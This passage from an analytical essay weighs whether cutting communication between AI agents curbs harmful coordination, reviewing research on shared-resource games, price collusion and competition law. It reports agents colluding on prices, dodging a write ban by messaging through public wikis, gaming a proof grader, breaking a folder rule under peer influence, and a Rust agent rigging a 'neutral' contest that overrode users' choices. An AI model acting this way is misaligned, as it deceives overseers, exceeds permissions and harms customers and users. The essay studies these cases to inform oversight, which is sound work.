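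The discussion helped partly by supplying arithmetic. When asked to choose a catch on their own, models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. But when Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, the resource lasted four months longer on average. An operator could provide that sentence without letting the agents talk to each other.

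Later studies have used newer models in similar settings, though none of the three described here repeats the comparison. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed all communication from GovSim and used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted 26.5% of the twelve months on average. Asking the agents to predict one another raised this only to 32.2%, because an agent that expected heavy fishing had a reason to fish first. When Yuan and colleagues told the agents to work out a fair division from what they could all see and from their public labels, A0 to A4, the resource lasted 85.2% of the time.

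Labels matter because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In a simpler test, two copies had to collect eight targets between them. At each step both chose a target at the same moment, without any message, and they got nothing if they chose the same one. If both copies choose with the same probabilities, they clash at least one time in eight at the first step. The chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is then at most

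7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%.

With labels and the new instructions, the agents collected everything within ten steps in 99.3% of attempts. An operator who closed the channel and also hid the agents' identities could therefore remove the substitute for communication too. The method also relied on all the agents having the same model and instructions, which may not be true of agents from rival firms.

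*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) had four agents draw on a shared energy reserve without any contact. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could renew itself as fast as they needed, and overdrew it when it could not. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to their own future supply, so the agents behaved as if they were impatient. The researchers did not test agents that could communicate, and agents that undervalue the future may still do so after a discussion.

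Letting agents make binding rules may help further, but only when there is enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a version of GovSim where agents could always talk and, in half of the main runs, could also pass laws that the software enforced. When fish were plentiful, groups lasted the full twelve rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% with them, though this difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, groups succeeded in 0% of runs without laws and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the others, then voted the proposal down.

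### Whether it is enough to let them talk

In most experiments that compare simpler games with and without a communication channel, agents do better when they can talk. In the Stag Hunt, a joint project yields a high reward only if everyone takes part, but no player gains by leaving once the others have joined. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a four-player pilot study in which one-word messages were enough to increase cooperation.

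*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied a game with a stronger temptation not to cooperate. Five agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60% and is then shared equally. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. But an agent that keeps its tokens while the others give all of theirs ends up with 45.6. The table gives the rate of cooperation in both games, counting any contribution above zero as cooperation in the pool game.

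| Game | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Stag Hunt, two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |
| Shared pool, public messages | 59% | 92% |
| Shared pool, private messages only | 59% | 70% |

Promises had a large effect in the pool game even though they weren't binding. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found something similar in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, which tested four small models. In each of four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, non-binding one-sentence messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by about 26 to 30 percentage points. These models seem to keep their word more often than we would expect from their payoffs alone. It would be unwise to count on that in agents that pursue their goals more single-mindedly.

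Some models already break their promises. Qwen Plus, one of the six models in the pool game, contributed nothing in the baseline test and reached only 62% even with every channel open, often promising contributions it did not make. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Communication can also help agents collude. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

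In the pool game, adding private messages to public ones did not raise average cooperation further, and private messages alone could lower it. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 55.5% of the time without messages and 31.5% with only private ones. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, whereas public messages created norms that the agents followed. An operator who banned private messages but kept public ones would have lost little cooperation in this game, though real disputes may involve facts that an agent can't safely publish.

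### Leaving disputes to an arbiter

Perhaps agents don't need direct contact, because a person or a central program could settle their disputes. In Anthropic's experiment with the three languages, a person would probably have done this best. Only the people who gave the instructions could say which language they wanted, and many of the agents that made peace asked for a human to intervene. For the overloaded queue, a scheduler that gave each agent a turn would have been enough. A company that owns the machines and runs all the agents can often resolve disputes this way, so it would lose little by keeping the agents apart.

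People are slow, however, and agents sending 30 requests a second can overwhelm a system before anyone reads a complaint. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-speed trading algorithms played a major role. Waiting can also reduce cooperation. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found that agents began to exploit slower responders as delays grew, without being told to. Very long delays reduced the exploitation again, so cooperation was lowest at intermediate delays. The delay from waiting for a human ruling might fall anywhere in that range, depending on how fast the agents act.

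The number of disputes could be a greater problem. A group of 1,200 agents, as many as were on the message board in the Hugging Face attack, contains 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. If one pair in a thousand had a dispute each day and a person needed ten minutes to settle each one, the work would take about 120 hours a day.

An AI arbiter would be faster but not necessarily better. In the pool game, a manager that could punish free riders raised cooperation among copies of Grok 3 from 16% to 100%. When the manager's job also paid a salary, five of the six models made private deals to win or keep it. In Rehm's starving fishery, giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised success from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference could be due to chance.

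Conflicts between agents of different principals are the hardest to resolve, because no single owner can impose an arbiter on them. In the earlier example of A and B, an arbiter that always splits the 100 hours equally gives a strong A 50, but A expects 70 from a fight, so it has no reason to obey unless someone can stop it from fighting. An arbiter that gives more to stronger agents encourages A to exaggerate its strength. The arbiter therefore faces the same problems of information and commitment as the agents. Firms could agree on contracts or mediators in advance, but these work by letting agents bind themselves, and blanket measures remove that ability.

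### Truces that the users did not ask for

Agents can also make peace in ways that fail their principals. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled which programming language to use by holding their own performance contest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. In its written reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The two losers conceded, handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

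One defence of the contest is that the program could end up in only one language, so at least two users had to be disappointed. If three equally matched agents fight, each user has a one-in-three chance of getting their language, and the fighting damages the program. A fair contest gives each user the same chance without the damage, and the users might well have agreed to one in advance. But nobody asked them, and a contest whose measures favour Rust does not give the other two an equal chance. The contest is a hard case for any rule meant to allow truces and forbid collusion, because the agents cooperated with one another and kept two of their three users from getting what they wanted.

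In the 98% figure, Anthropic counted any resolution that all three agents accepted. These truces include both appeals to a human and private contests, and Anthropic does not report how many there were of each. The figure measures how often the agents stopped fighting, not how often they served their users well.

An operator could instruct agents to stop and report to their users whenever they discover that their orders conflict. That would return the decision to the people entitled to make it, and the agents would not have to bargain with each other. But the agents would still need to learn what the others had been told, since every agent in the experiment at first assumed the conflict was sabotage.

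## Whether restrictions stop the coordination they target

Harmful coordination may continue even if an operator accepts these drawbacks and closes a channel. Agents may be able to coordinate without that channel, or they may find another one. Closing it can also silence agents that would have used it to object or raise an alarm.

### Sellers that exchange no messages

Anthropic used a pricing game to test whether agents need a direct channel to collude. Three to eight agents sold goods they bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war would burn everyone's margin and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to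 the penny, because they could all read a public board of listings.

Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices do not prove it. Sellers with identical costs also charge the same price when strong competition pushes prices down to just above cost. Anthropic reports neither how high the prices were nor how many games it ran, so closing the channel may have achieved nothing, or it may have made the goods much cheaper even though the sellers kept copying one another's prices.

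In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five copies of GPT-4.1 sell metal to five buyers, also AI agents, over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In ten sessions, each seller could send the others one message a round, and in ten more they could not. When the sellers could communicate, they consistently asked for more than $90, and their asking prices converged. When they could not, they stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds, though their written reasoning still showed some willingness to cooperate.

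Closing the channel therefore lowered sellers' asking prices. It is less certain that buyers gained much, because the average completed trade cost $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Sellers that could exchange messages earned less in total, probably because their high prices lost them sales.

Pressure from management affected prices more than the sellers' message channel did. When Agrawal and colleagues added a message from a chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. They also tested an overseer that read the sellers' messages and, if it saw clear collusion, limited them to five characters each. The overseer lowered the average price to $86.24 without the threat, but only to $96.16 with it.

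### How silent collusion depends on the sellers

Pricing software could collude without communicating before language models were used to set prices. Much of the research goes back to the Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models also reach prices above the competitive level, quickly and without instructions to do so, partly out of concern about starting a price war. Small, seemingly innocent changes in the wording of the models' instructions had a large effect on prices.

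Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which conditions collusion depends on. Their sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1, saw their own sales and profits, and could not write to one another. The researchers told some sellers to maximise profit over a long period and others to care only about the present. In one version, one seller had less access to its rival's past prices than the other did.

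| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |

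Here, two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, with no channel for an operator to close. Patience matters for the same reason δ did in the calculation about repeated dealings. Access to data matters because a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when the rival has cheated, so its threat to retaliate is weak. The number of sellers also matters, although three did better together than two. Five sellers achieved very little without communicating, which may help explain why Agrawal's five needed messages to keep their prices up.

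Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between AI sellers is fragile, because real firms will differ in patience, data and model size. Their results support this for patience and data, but not for model size. When the models differed in size, the larger one led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference gave each a role.

### What sellers can see

If sellers that don't communicate collude by watching one another, an operator could restrict what they see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of running a pricing agent in a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. In one, the agent set a price each period after reading the raw record of past prices, including its rival's. In the other, it read a summary of its own results every 25 periods and assigned a probability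 to each possible price, and software used those probabilities to draw the prices. Two agents of the first type could keep prices above the competitive level, but with two of the second type, prices moved towards it.

The two arrangements differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. Hiding a rival's prices is also not a reliable remedy. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that read the raw record with one that could not see its rival's prices, the first could hold its own price high as an anchor, and the second learned how far below that it could charge at a good profit. Sometimes the first briefly cut its price to win customers, then returned to the high price. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost this way.

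Restricting what agents can observe also interferes with useful activity. Customers need to see prices to compare them, and a seller's agent can usually look wherever a customer can, so hiding prices from the agent would usually hide them from customers too. The silent agents in Yuan and colleagues' fishery game divided the catch using information they could all see. Hiding that information to prevent silent collusion would also have stopped them from cooperating.

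Firms could instead use simple learning algorithms, some of them similar to the ones that Nisan and Zerah proved cannot collude. Bichler and colleagues found that these usually reach competitive prices, but slowly. Markets made up only of sellers that learned from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods, which is more than a year at one price a minute. Language-model agents earned more than these learners while the learners were still experimenting, so a firm has a reason to switch to the kind of agent that can collude. The advantage mostly disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

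### Whether anyone enforces the high prices

High prices alone do not prove that sellers are coordinating. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a cartel exists only if its members would punish one that cheats. To test this, they copied a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They then compared the other seller's behaviour in the copy and the original.

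Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. If the other still charges 1.81 in the next period, it is not punishing the cut. A seller maximizing only that period's profit would lower its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, or about 0.05 to 0.08. To count as punishment, the response has to be larger than that, and the seller that cheated has to end up no better off than if it had not cut its price.

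Q-learners in Calvano's game punished rivals that undercut them. They cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the rival had, and cheating lost money. Of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting, and only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices. Some of the other models charged high prices regardless of what their rival did. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money in the game by ten, which is like switching currency and should not affect a seller that understands its market. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B went from 1.86 to 0.98. It seems to have based its prices on the size of the numbers it was given.

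A seller that ignores its rivals is not coordinating with them, so measures against coordination will not lower its prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that high prices hurt customers whatever process produces them, but the remedy depends on the process. Measures that hinder retaliation, such as one-off encounters, do not correct a model that misjudges its market, which might need only better instructions. In some of the reported cases where closing channels failed to stop collusion, the agents may therefore not have been colluding.

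That is less reassuring about agents that firms train or tune for profit. Tran and Yu trained small language models against a rival that kept undercutting them, and the models learned to match its cuts. Paired with copies of themselves, these models earned close to what a cartel would earn, and in four of nine training runs they also punished cheating enough to make it unprofitable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when software rewrote agents' prompts to raise profits, silent collusion became more stable and carried over to markets with different demand. A firm might train its agents or optimize their prompts in these ways without meaning to join a cartel, and closing a message channel would not help its customers.

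### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model can end up acting together without watching one another. What an agent does depends on its model, its instructions and tools, and what it has read so far, so two agents that share all of these will usually do much the same thing, even when they could have done almost anything. Anthropic ran a writing workshop in which agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

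The 18 agents out of 30 that gave their branch of the code the same name illustrate how strong this can be. Suppose each copy picks the popular name with probability 0.6, independently of the rest. Two copies will then agree at least

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

of the time. Two people choosing evenly among ten names would agree only 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10% of the time. The copies need no contact for this, because they share a cause.

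People can also coordinate without communicating, by choosing whatever seems to stand out. Two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Economists call such a choice a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how human players and more than 20 models use focal points. For sellers, a round price might be a focal point. Copies of one model have an advantage here, since whatever stands out to one will probably stand out to the others.

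Agents can act alike without cooperating. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, agents that all cheated at once were worse off for it. Anthropic worries more generally that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others will make it too. Whether similarity helps a cartel depends on what the copies are already inclined to do, since copies that would all keep prices high anyway don't need to agree on it.

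An operator can reduce the similarity by varying the agents' models, instructions and information. Anthropic expects agents elsewhere to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But the evidence that variety prevents collusion is mixed. In Agrawal's auctions, groups that combined GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended up asking slightly less than the competitive price, yet their average total profit was the highest of any combination of models.

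### Notes on public websites

Restrictions also fail when agents get around them. OpenAI's agents did this inside the company's own systems before the attack on Hugging Face, and in September 2026 researchers reported that agents had also done it on the public internet. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety non-profit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had been searching for signs of unauthorised activity. According to Reuters, they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

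The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the researchers' report in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*. He puts the number of posts at 18,000 and dates the activity to mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers believe the agents had a task that involved looking things up online, with permission to read web pages but not to write on them. The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

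Others then looked for more sites, and their counts differ. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reviewed findings from six investigators or groups. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10. Reuters could not verify each claim. The counts can't be added together because most of the investigators found the same core group of sites. Many relied on indirect signs, such as the same text or username appearing on several sites, or questions about the same obscure statistics. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that the total was above 10, and Von Arx called all the estimates incomplete.

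OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used, but said a wider review had so far found nothing matching the severity or scale of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters describes the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, but DseWiki's operator still spent hours cleaning up. If the researchers are right about the agents' instructions, the ban on writing moved the agents' conversation to a stranger's website.

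The incident is weaker evidence against restrictions than it may seem. Agents' activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, which the researchers attribute to the company's intervention. Closing a channel can apparently work once the operator knows it exists. Reuters gives only a range of months for the activity on the other sites, so we cannot tell whether agents moved there after the wiki activity fell or were already using them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new sites a week after the first report. This suggests that finding channels is harder than closing them, at least when they are on sites the operator doesn't control.

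### A swarm that could talk openly

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published that September, describes a contrasting case. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would reject any attempt to get around verification.

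The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run began at 11:18 and that the swarm had honestly solved 37 of the conjectures by 12:15. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the grader that let it turn an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement. The false proofs went into the library with the others, and agents that came there to learn good technique found them and worked out the trick. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

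Clark quotes the paper's division of the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | cheated despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused to cheat and opposed it |
| Unaware | 62% | kept working on honest proofs until none were left |

Some honest agents started cheating partly because they had seen false proofs pass without consequence. One concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof. An honest agent could spend a long time on a problem that a cheating agent then took in moments.

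More agents protested than cheated. One agent, prover-beta, audited the library, told three others privately that they had been swindled, and stopped proving theorems until somebody restored the contest's integrity. Another, prover-rho, built a test file to confirm the flaw but declined to exploit it, warned everyone on the public board, and quit. A third guessed that the exercise might be a test of the agents' honesty, but still demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and some of the agents exploiting the grader proposed technical fixes for it.

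The agents had an address for bugs and grievances, which they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the researchers saw them after the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so their protests did not stop anything.

### The case for giving agents a channel

DeepMind's researchers draw a conclusion about restrictions from this. The Indian Express quotes their argument, which has roughly four steps.

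1. Agents that lack a legitimate channel are encouraged to build their own, as OpenAI's did.
2. Nobody monitors the channels that agents build for themselves.
3. Open channels let both people and other agents notice misconduct.
4. So developers should provide channels that agents want to use and that people can audit.

They add that developers can no longer really choose between single agents and groups, because groups will form anyway, through hidden channels if necessary. In their view, the remaining choice is whether anyone designs the setting with its governance in mind. They borrow from Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. The shared library is such a resource, and they suggest protecting it with rules that the agents help to make and penalties that grow with repeated offences.

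The second half of this argument is stronger. Cheating is easier to catch when it leaves a public trace, and the whistleblowers could audit the false proofs only because the library displayed them. Hardly any of the agents in the Hugging Face attack considered alerting anyone outside the group. In DeepMind's swarm, 24 of 100 agents objected in some way, and several wrote to the organisers. The difference could come from having an address for complaints, but it could just as easily come from the model, the explicit rule against cheating, or the fact that the cheaters were taking problems from the agents that complained. Rewards for reporting might lead more agents to object.

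However, the same channels spread the cheating. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating, and this is only partly right. One agent would still have found the flaw. But 14 agents used it, and on average each of them took

34 / 14 ≈ 2.4

of the remaining problems. If the discoverer had been working alone at that pace, it would have taken two or three problems in 27 minutes, and the honest agents would have had more time for the rest. It might have gone faster without competitors, and others might have found the same flaw, since copies tend to think of the same things. Still, the library clearly saved the other cheats the trouble of discovering it. Warnings travelled less well. The problems were gone before 62 agents noticed anything wrong.

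A narrower restriction might have kept the audit and slowed the spread. The system published every accepted proof immediately and automatically. It could have held each proof until a second checker reviewed it, and prover-beta could have been that checker. The operator also had every file from the start and could have audited them without the agents' help. The value of protecting the agents' warnings depends on whether the agents notice things the operator's own checks would miss, and whether somebody reads the warnings.

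Agents may also copy misconduct they see, even when no one recommends it. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test of this by Check Point, a security company. Check Point sells software for controlling AI agents, so its results deserve some caution. The company told an agent not to open a certain folder, then asked it to write a report that required a file from that folder. The agent could read updates from ten scripted teammates. When teammates argued for breaking the rule, the agent broke it less often, in 9 to 17% of runs instead of 33%. It broke the rule more often when teammates first promised to obey and then simply reported that they had opened the folder.

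| Teammates that changed their minds | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

In more than 400 of these violations, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason. A monitor that checked for agents urging one another to misbehave, or that relied on an agent's own explanation, would have missed the teammates' influence. However, the company had adjusted the task so that the agent started out undecided, and it tested only one model. DeepMind's converts also changed their behavior after watching others, but they made up only 5% of the swarm.

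### Isolation that fails and isolation that holds

DeepMind's paper can't show whether its swarm would have done better or worse without channels. It is a case study, and the published accounts describe no comparison group of agents kept apart. The detailed figures come from one run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in others, which suggests the result was not a fluke but doesn't show what the channels contributed.

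The first step of the argument, that agents without a channel will build one, has a different weakness because it rests on cases where isolation failed. A run in which agents found no way to reach one another leaves no message board to discover and doesn't make the news. Two known failures, even very large ones, are not enough to establish how often isolation held in OpenAI's other runs. They also involved particular gaps: a package service that agents could write to, and websites that accepted text from agents meant only to read. Agents on machines without such gaps might have tried just as hard to build a channel and failed.

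It is also unclear whether giving agents an official channel makes them less likely to seek an unofficial one. If OpenAI is right, its agents picked up the habit of communicating from their training with an approved message tool, then did so without authorisation. DeepMind's agents had three legitimate channels and no obvious need for a fourth, so their behaviour does not show what they would do if the operator removed those channels, or if they had something to hide from whoever was monitoring them.

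What the argument needs is a figure for how often isolation leaks. Write h for the average harm in a run with an open, monitored channel, H for the average harm when agents set up a hidden one, and q for the chance that they manage it. Assume that isolation prevents the harm completely when it holds. Leaving aside the useful work it costs, isolation is then the safer choice if

qH < h, or q < h/H.

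If hidden channels are five times as harmful as monitored ones, isolation is safer as long as it leaks in fewer than one run in five. If they are a hundred times as harmful, it has to leak in fewer than one run in 100. DeepMind's researchers may well be right that hidden channels are much worse, but that alone does not favour open ones, since the leak rate could be very small. Silent collusion complicates the comparison because it can continue even when isolation never leaks. OpenAI could estimate the leak rate for its own systems by checking how many of the runs it meant to isolate contain messages from other agents.

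## How to tell permitted cooperation from forbidden

An operator who finds messages between agents it meant to isolate has to decide whether they matter. The messages might contain a plan to break into another company, or a tip about a bug. Every selective measure depends on this kind of decision, because a monitor can allow useful cooperation only if someone has specified what it should detect.

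### Four possible criteria

Definitions of collusion and collective power-seeking suggest four criteria. Each compares what agents do as a group with what they would have done separately.

| Criterion | Forbid coordination if |
|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | it leaves somebody worse off who is not the principal of any agent in the group |
| Lack of authorisation | the principal of at least one agent neither approved it nor gave the agent discretion that covers it |
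| Secrecy | the agents' overseers could not learn of it from the records they normally check |
| Growth | it leaves the group with more access, computing power, money or influence than its members had before |

Taken literally, the harm criterion would forbid almost any successful teamwork between firms, since it takes customers from their rivals. An operator has to exclude losses from fair competition, which requires knowing what fair competition would look like. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody may know this for new uses of AI.

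The secrecy criterion depends on what overseers can see, because motives are hard to establish. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seldom tried to hide from people, but their message board was invisible to anyone who didn't search a package cache. Overseers can also miss coordination that happens in public. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs, and also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An overseer could have read the repositories, but only after learning where to look.

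The growth criterion covers some work that operators want. For example, Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm ended up with a long list of security flaws, which could be used to gain access to a great deal of software.

### Four hard cases

An operator that tells agents to work alone on a test should forbid them to help one another, even if every solution is genuine. The operator wants to know what one agent can do, and may rely on the answer when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Agents helped one another in a similar way on the board that later hosted the Hugging Face attack. METR found that most of the activity in the board's early hours was agents working together on valid solutions, and that some agents with identical tasks formed teams. Such help is a minor offence, but by 10 July most messages on the board were about tricking the scorer. The honest help may not have led to the cheating,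 but it gave agents a reason to gather where they later planned it.

In the second case, agents jointly stop work to protest cheating, as one agent in DeepMind's swarm did alone. An operator should allow this, because agents that aren't allowed to refuse can only cheat too or lose to those that do. When agents refuse openly, the operator loses little beyond the unfinished work.

The contest between Mythos 5 agents over a programming language is harder to judge. The agents were right to stop fighting, but it was not their place to decide which users would get their way. According to Anthropic, the Rust agent called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". A sensible rule would let agents stop fighting but forbid them from treating the result of a contest as final.

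Finally, sellers' agents might match prices above the competitive level without communicating. Customers would lose, so someone who cares about them would want to forbid this, although a ban may be hard to enforce.

The table applies each criterion to these cases. A cross marks a verdict that differs from the one in the last column.

| Case | Harm | Authorisation | Secrecy | Growth | Sensible verdict |
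|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help on a solo test | allow ✗ | forbid | forbid if on a hidden board | allow ✗ | forbid |
| Boycott | allow | forbid ✗ | allow | allow, unless it wins influence | allow |
| Contest | allow ✗ | forbid | allow ✗ | allow ✗ | forbid |
| Silent price matching | forbid | allow ✗ | allow ✗ | allow ✗ | forbid |

Checking for secrecy gives the right answer on the solo test, but for a poor reason, since the agents could have given the same help in a channel that their overseers read. The contest passes the secrecy test if the agents negotiated in files that their users could open. It also passes the growth test, because the three agents already controlled the machine between them and the contest only moved control of the program to one. Price matching passes both tests too, because the sellers use public listings and the extra profit goes to their firms. The firms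 also told their agents to maximise profit, so the agents had authority to charge whatever earned the most.

The harm and authorisation criteria each give the wrong result in two cases, four different cases in all. A rule that forbids coordination only if it is both harmful and unauthorised would allow all four, three of them wrongly. A rule that forbids it if it is either harmful or unauthorised would be wrong only in forbidding the boycott. An exception can correct that by always letting agents stop their own work, say openly why, and refer the matter to their principals, provided they don't prevent anyone else from doing the work. The exception also allows the ceasefire before the contest, which the authorisation criterion alone would forbid because no user had approved it.

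The rule gets all four cases right, but this is weak evidence for it because the exception exists only to fix one of them. The rule also gets some other cases right. It allows Anthropic's bug-hunting swarm, which had permission and harmed nobody. It forbids the cartel between Delivery Hero and Glovo, even though both firms had approved it, and it forbids using repositories to coordinate between evaluation runs that were meant to be separate.

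The exception for open refusal is riskier when many copies of one model refuse the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly declined to help shut down other models, and an operator can normally give such a job to somebody else. If every available model declines, the operator may have nobody left to do it, and the agents then have a veto even if none of them physically prevents the shutdown. An operator could reduce this risk by making sure that a person or a simple program can do the most important jobs.

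The rule also depends on how principals give permission. If agents may do only what a principal has expressly approved, one agent can't warn another about a fault in shared software unless somebody foresaw the need. But agents that may do anything nobody has prohibited can exploit every gap in their instructions. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties for coordination could make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. Principals can avoid the worst problems of both rules by giving agents discretion for low-risk help and requiring express approval for anything that affects other users or adds access. Growth is more useful as a reason to ask permission than as the definition of wrongdoing.

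### How competition law handles the same problem

Judges have had to distinguish cartels from useful joint ventures for more than a century. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so in Standard Oil v. United States (1911) the Supreme Court read the Act as covering only unreasonable restraints. In the European Union, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly bans agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if they contain no unnecessary restrictions and do not eliminate competition.

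Courts condemn some types of agreement without examining their effects. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court held that competitors who fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that the prices were reasonable. EU courts treat such agreements as "restrictions by object". In Cartes Bancaires (2014), however, the Court of Justice limited that category to agreements so harmful by nature that courts need not examine their effects.

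A simple calculation shows why a crude rule can make sense. Suppose a harmful agreement costs the public 10, a useful one is worth 10, and an investigation costs 1 and always reaches the right answer before any harm occurs. If 95 out of 100 agreements of some type are harmful, a ban on the whole type sacrifices

5 × 10 = 50,

while investigating all of them costs 100. If only half are harmful, the ban sacrifices 500, and investigating still costs 100. Outright bans therefore suit types of agreement that are almost always harmful. They still catch some that might be useful. In United States v. Topco (1972), small grocery chains had divided up territories for a shared store brand, which they said helped them compete with larger chains. The Supreme Court condemned the arrangement anyway.

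American courts judge most other agreements by their effects. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in Ohio v. American Express (2018), the plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant can respond by showing a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can then show that less restrictive means would have achieved it. Courts apply this test even to some agreements that look like price-fixing. In Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979), thousands of composers sold their music through one licence at a common fee. The Court declined to rule this automatically illegal, partly because no composer could have offered the same product alone. A swarm that pools its discoveries has a similar defence if its members could not produce the result separately.

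Courts also allow a restriction that a legitimate venture needs. Judge William Howard Taft explained this doctrine of "ancillary restraints" in United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel (1898). Someone who sells a business may promise not to compete with the buyer for a while, because otherwise the seller could take back the customers the buyer had paid for. But the pipe makers in Addyston had divided contracts among themselves only to avoid competition. The European Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in Remia v. Commission (1985), where it upheld a decision to cut a seller's ten-year promise not to compete to four years because the sale did not need a longer one.

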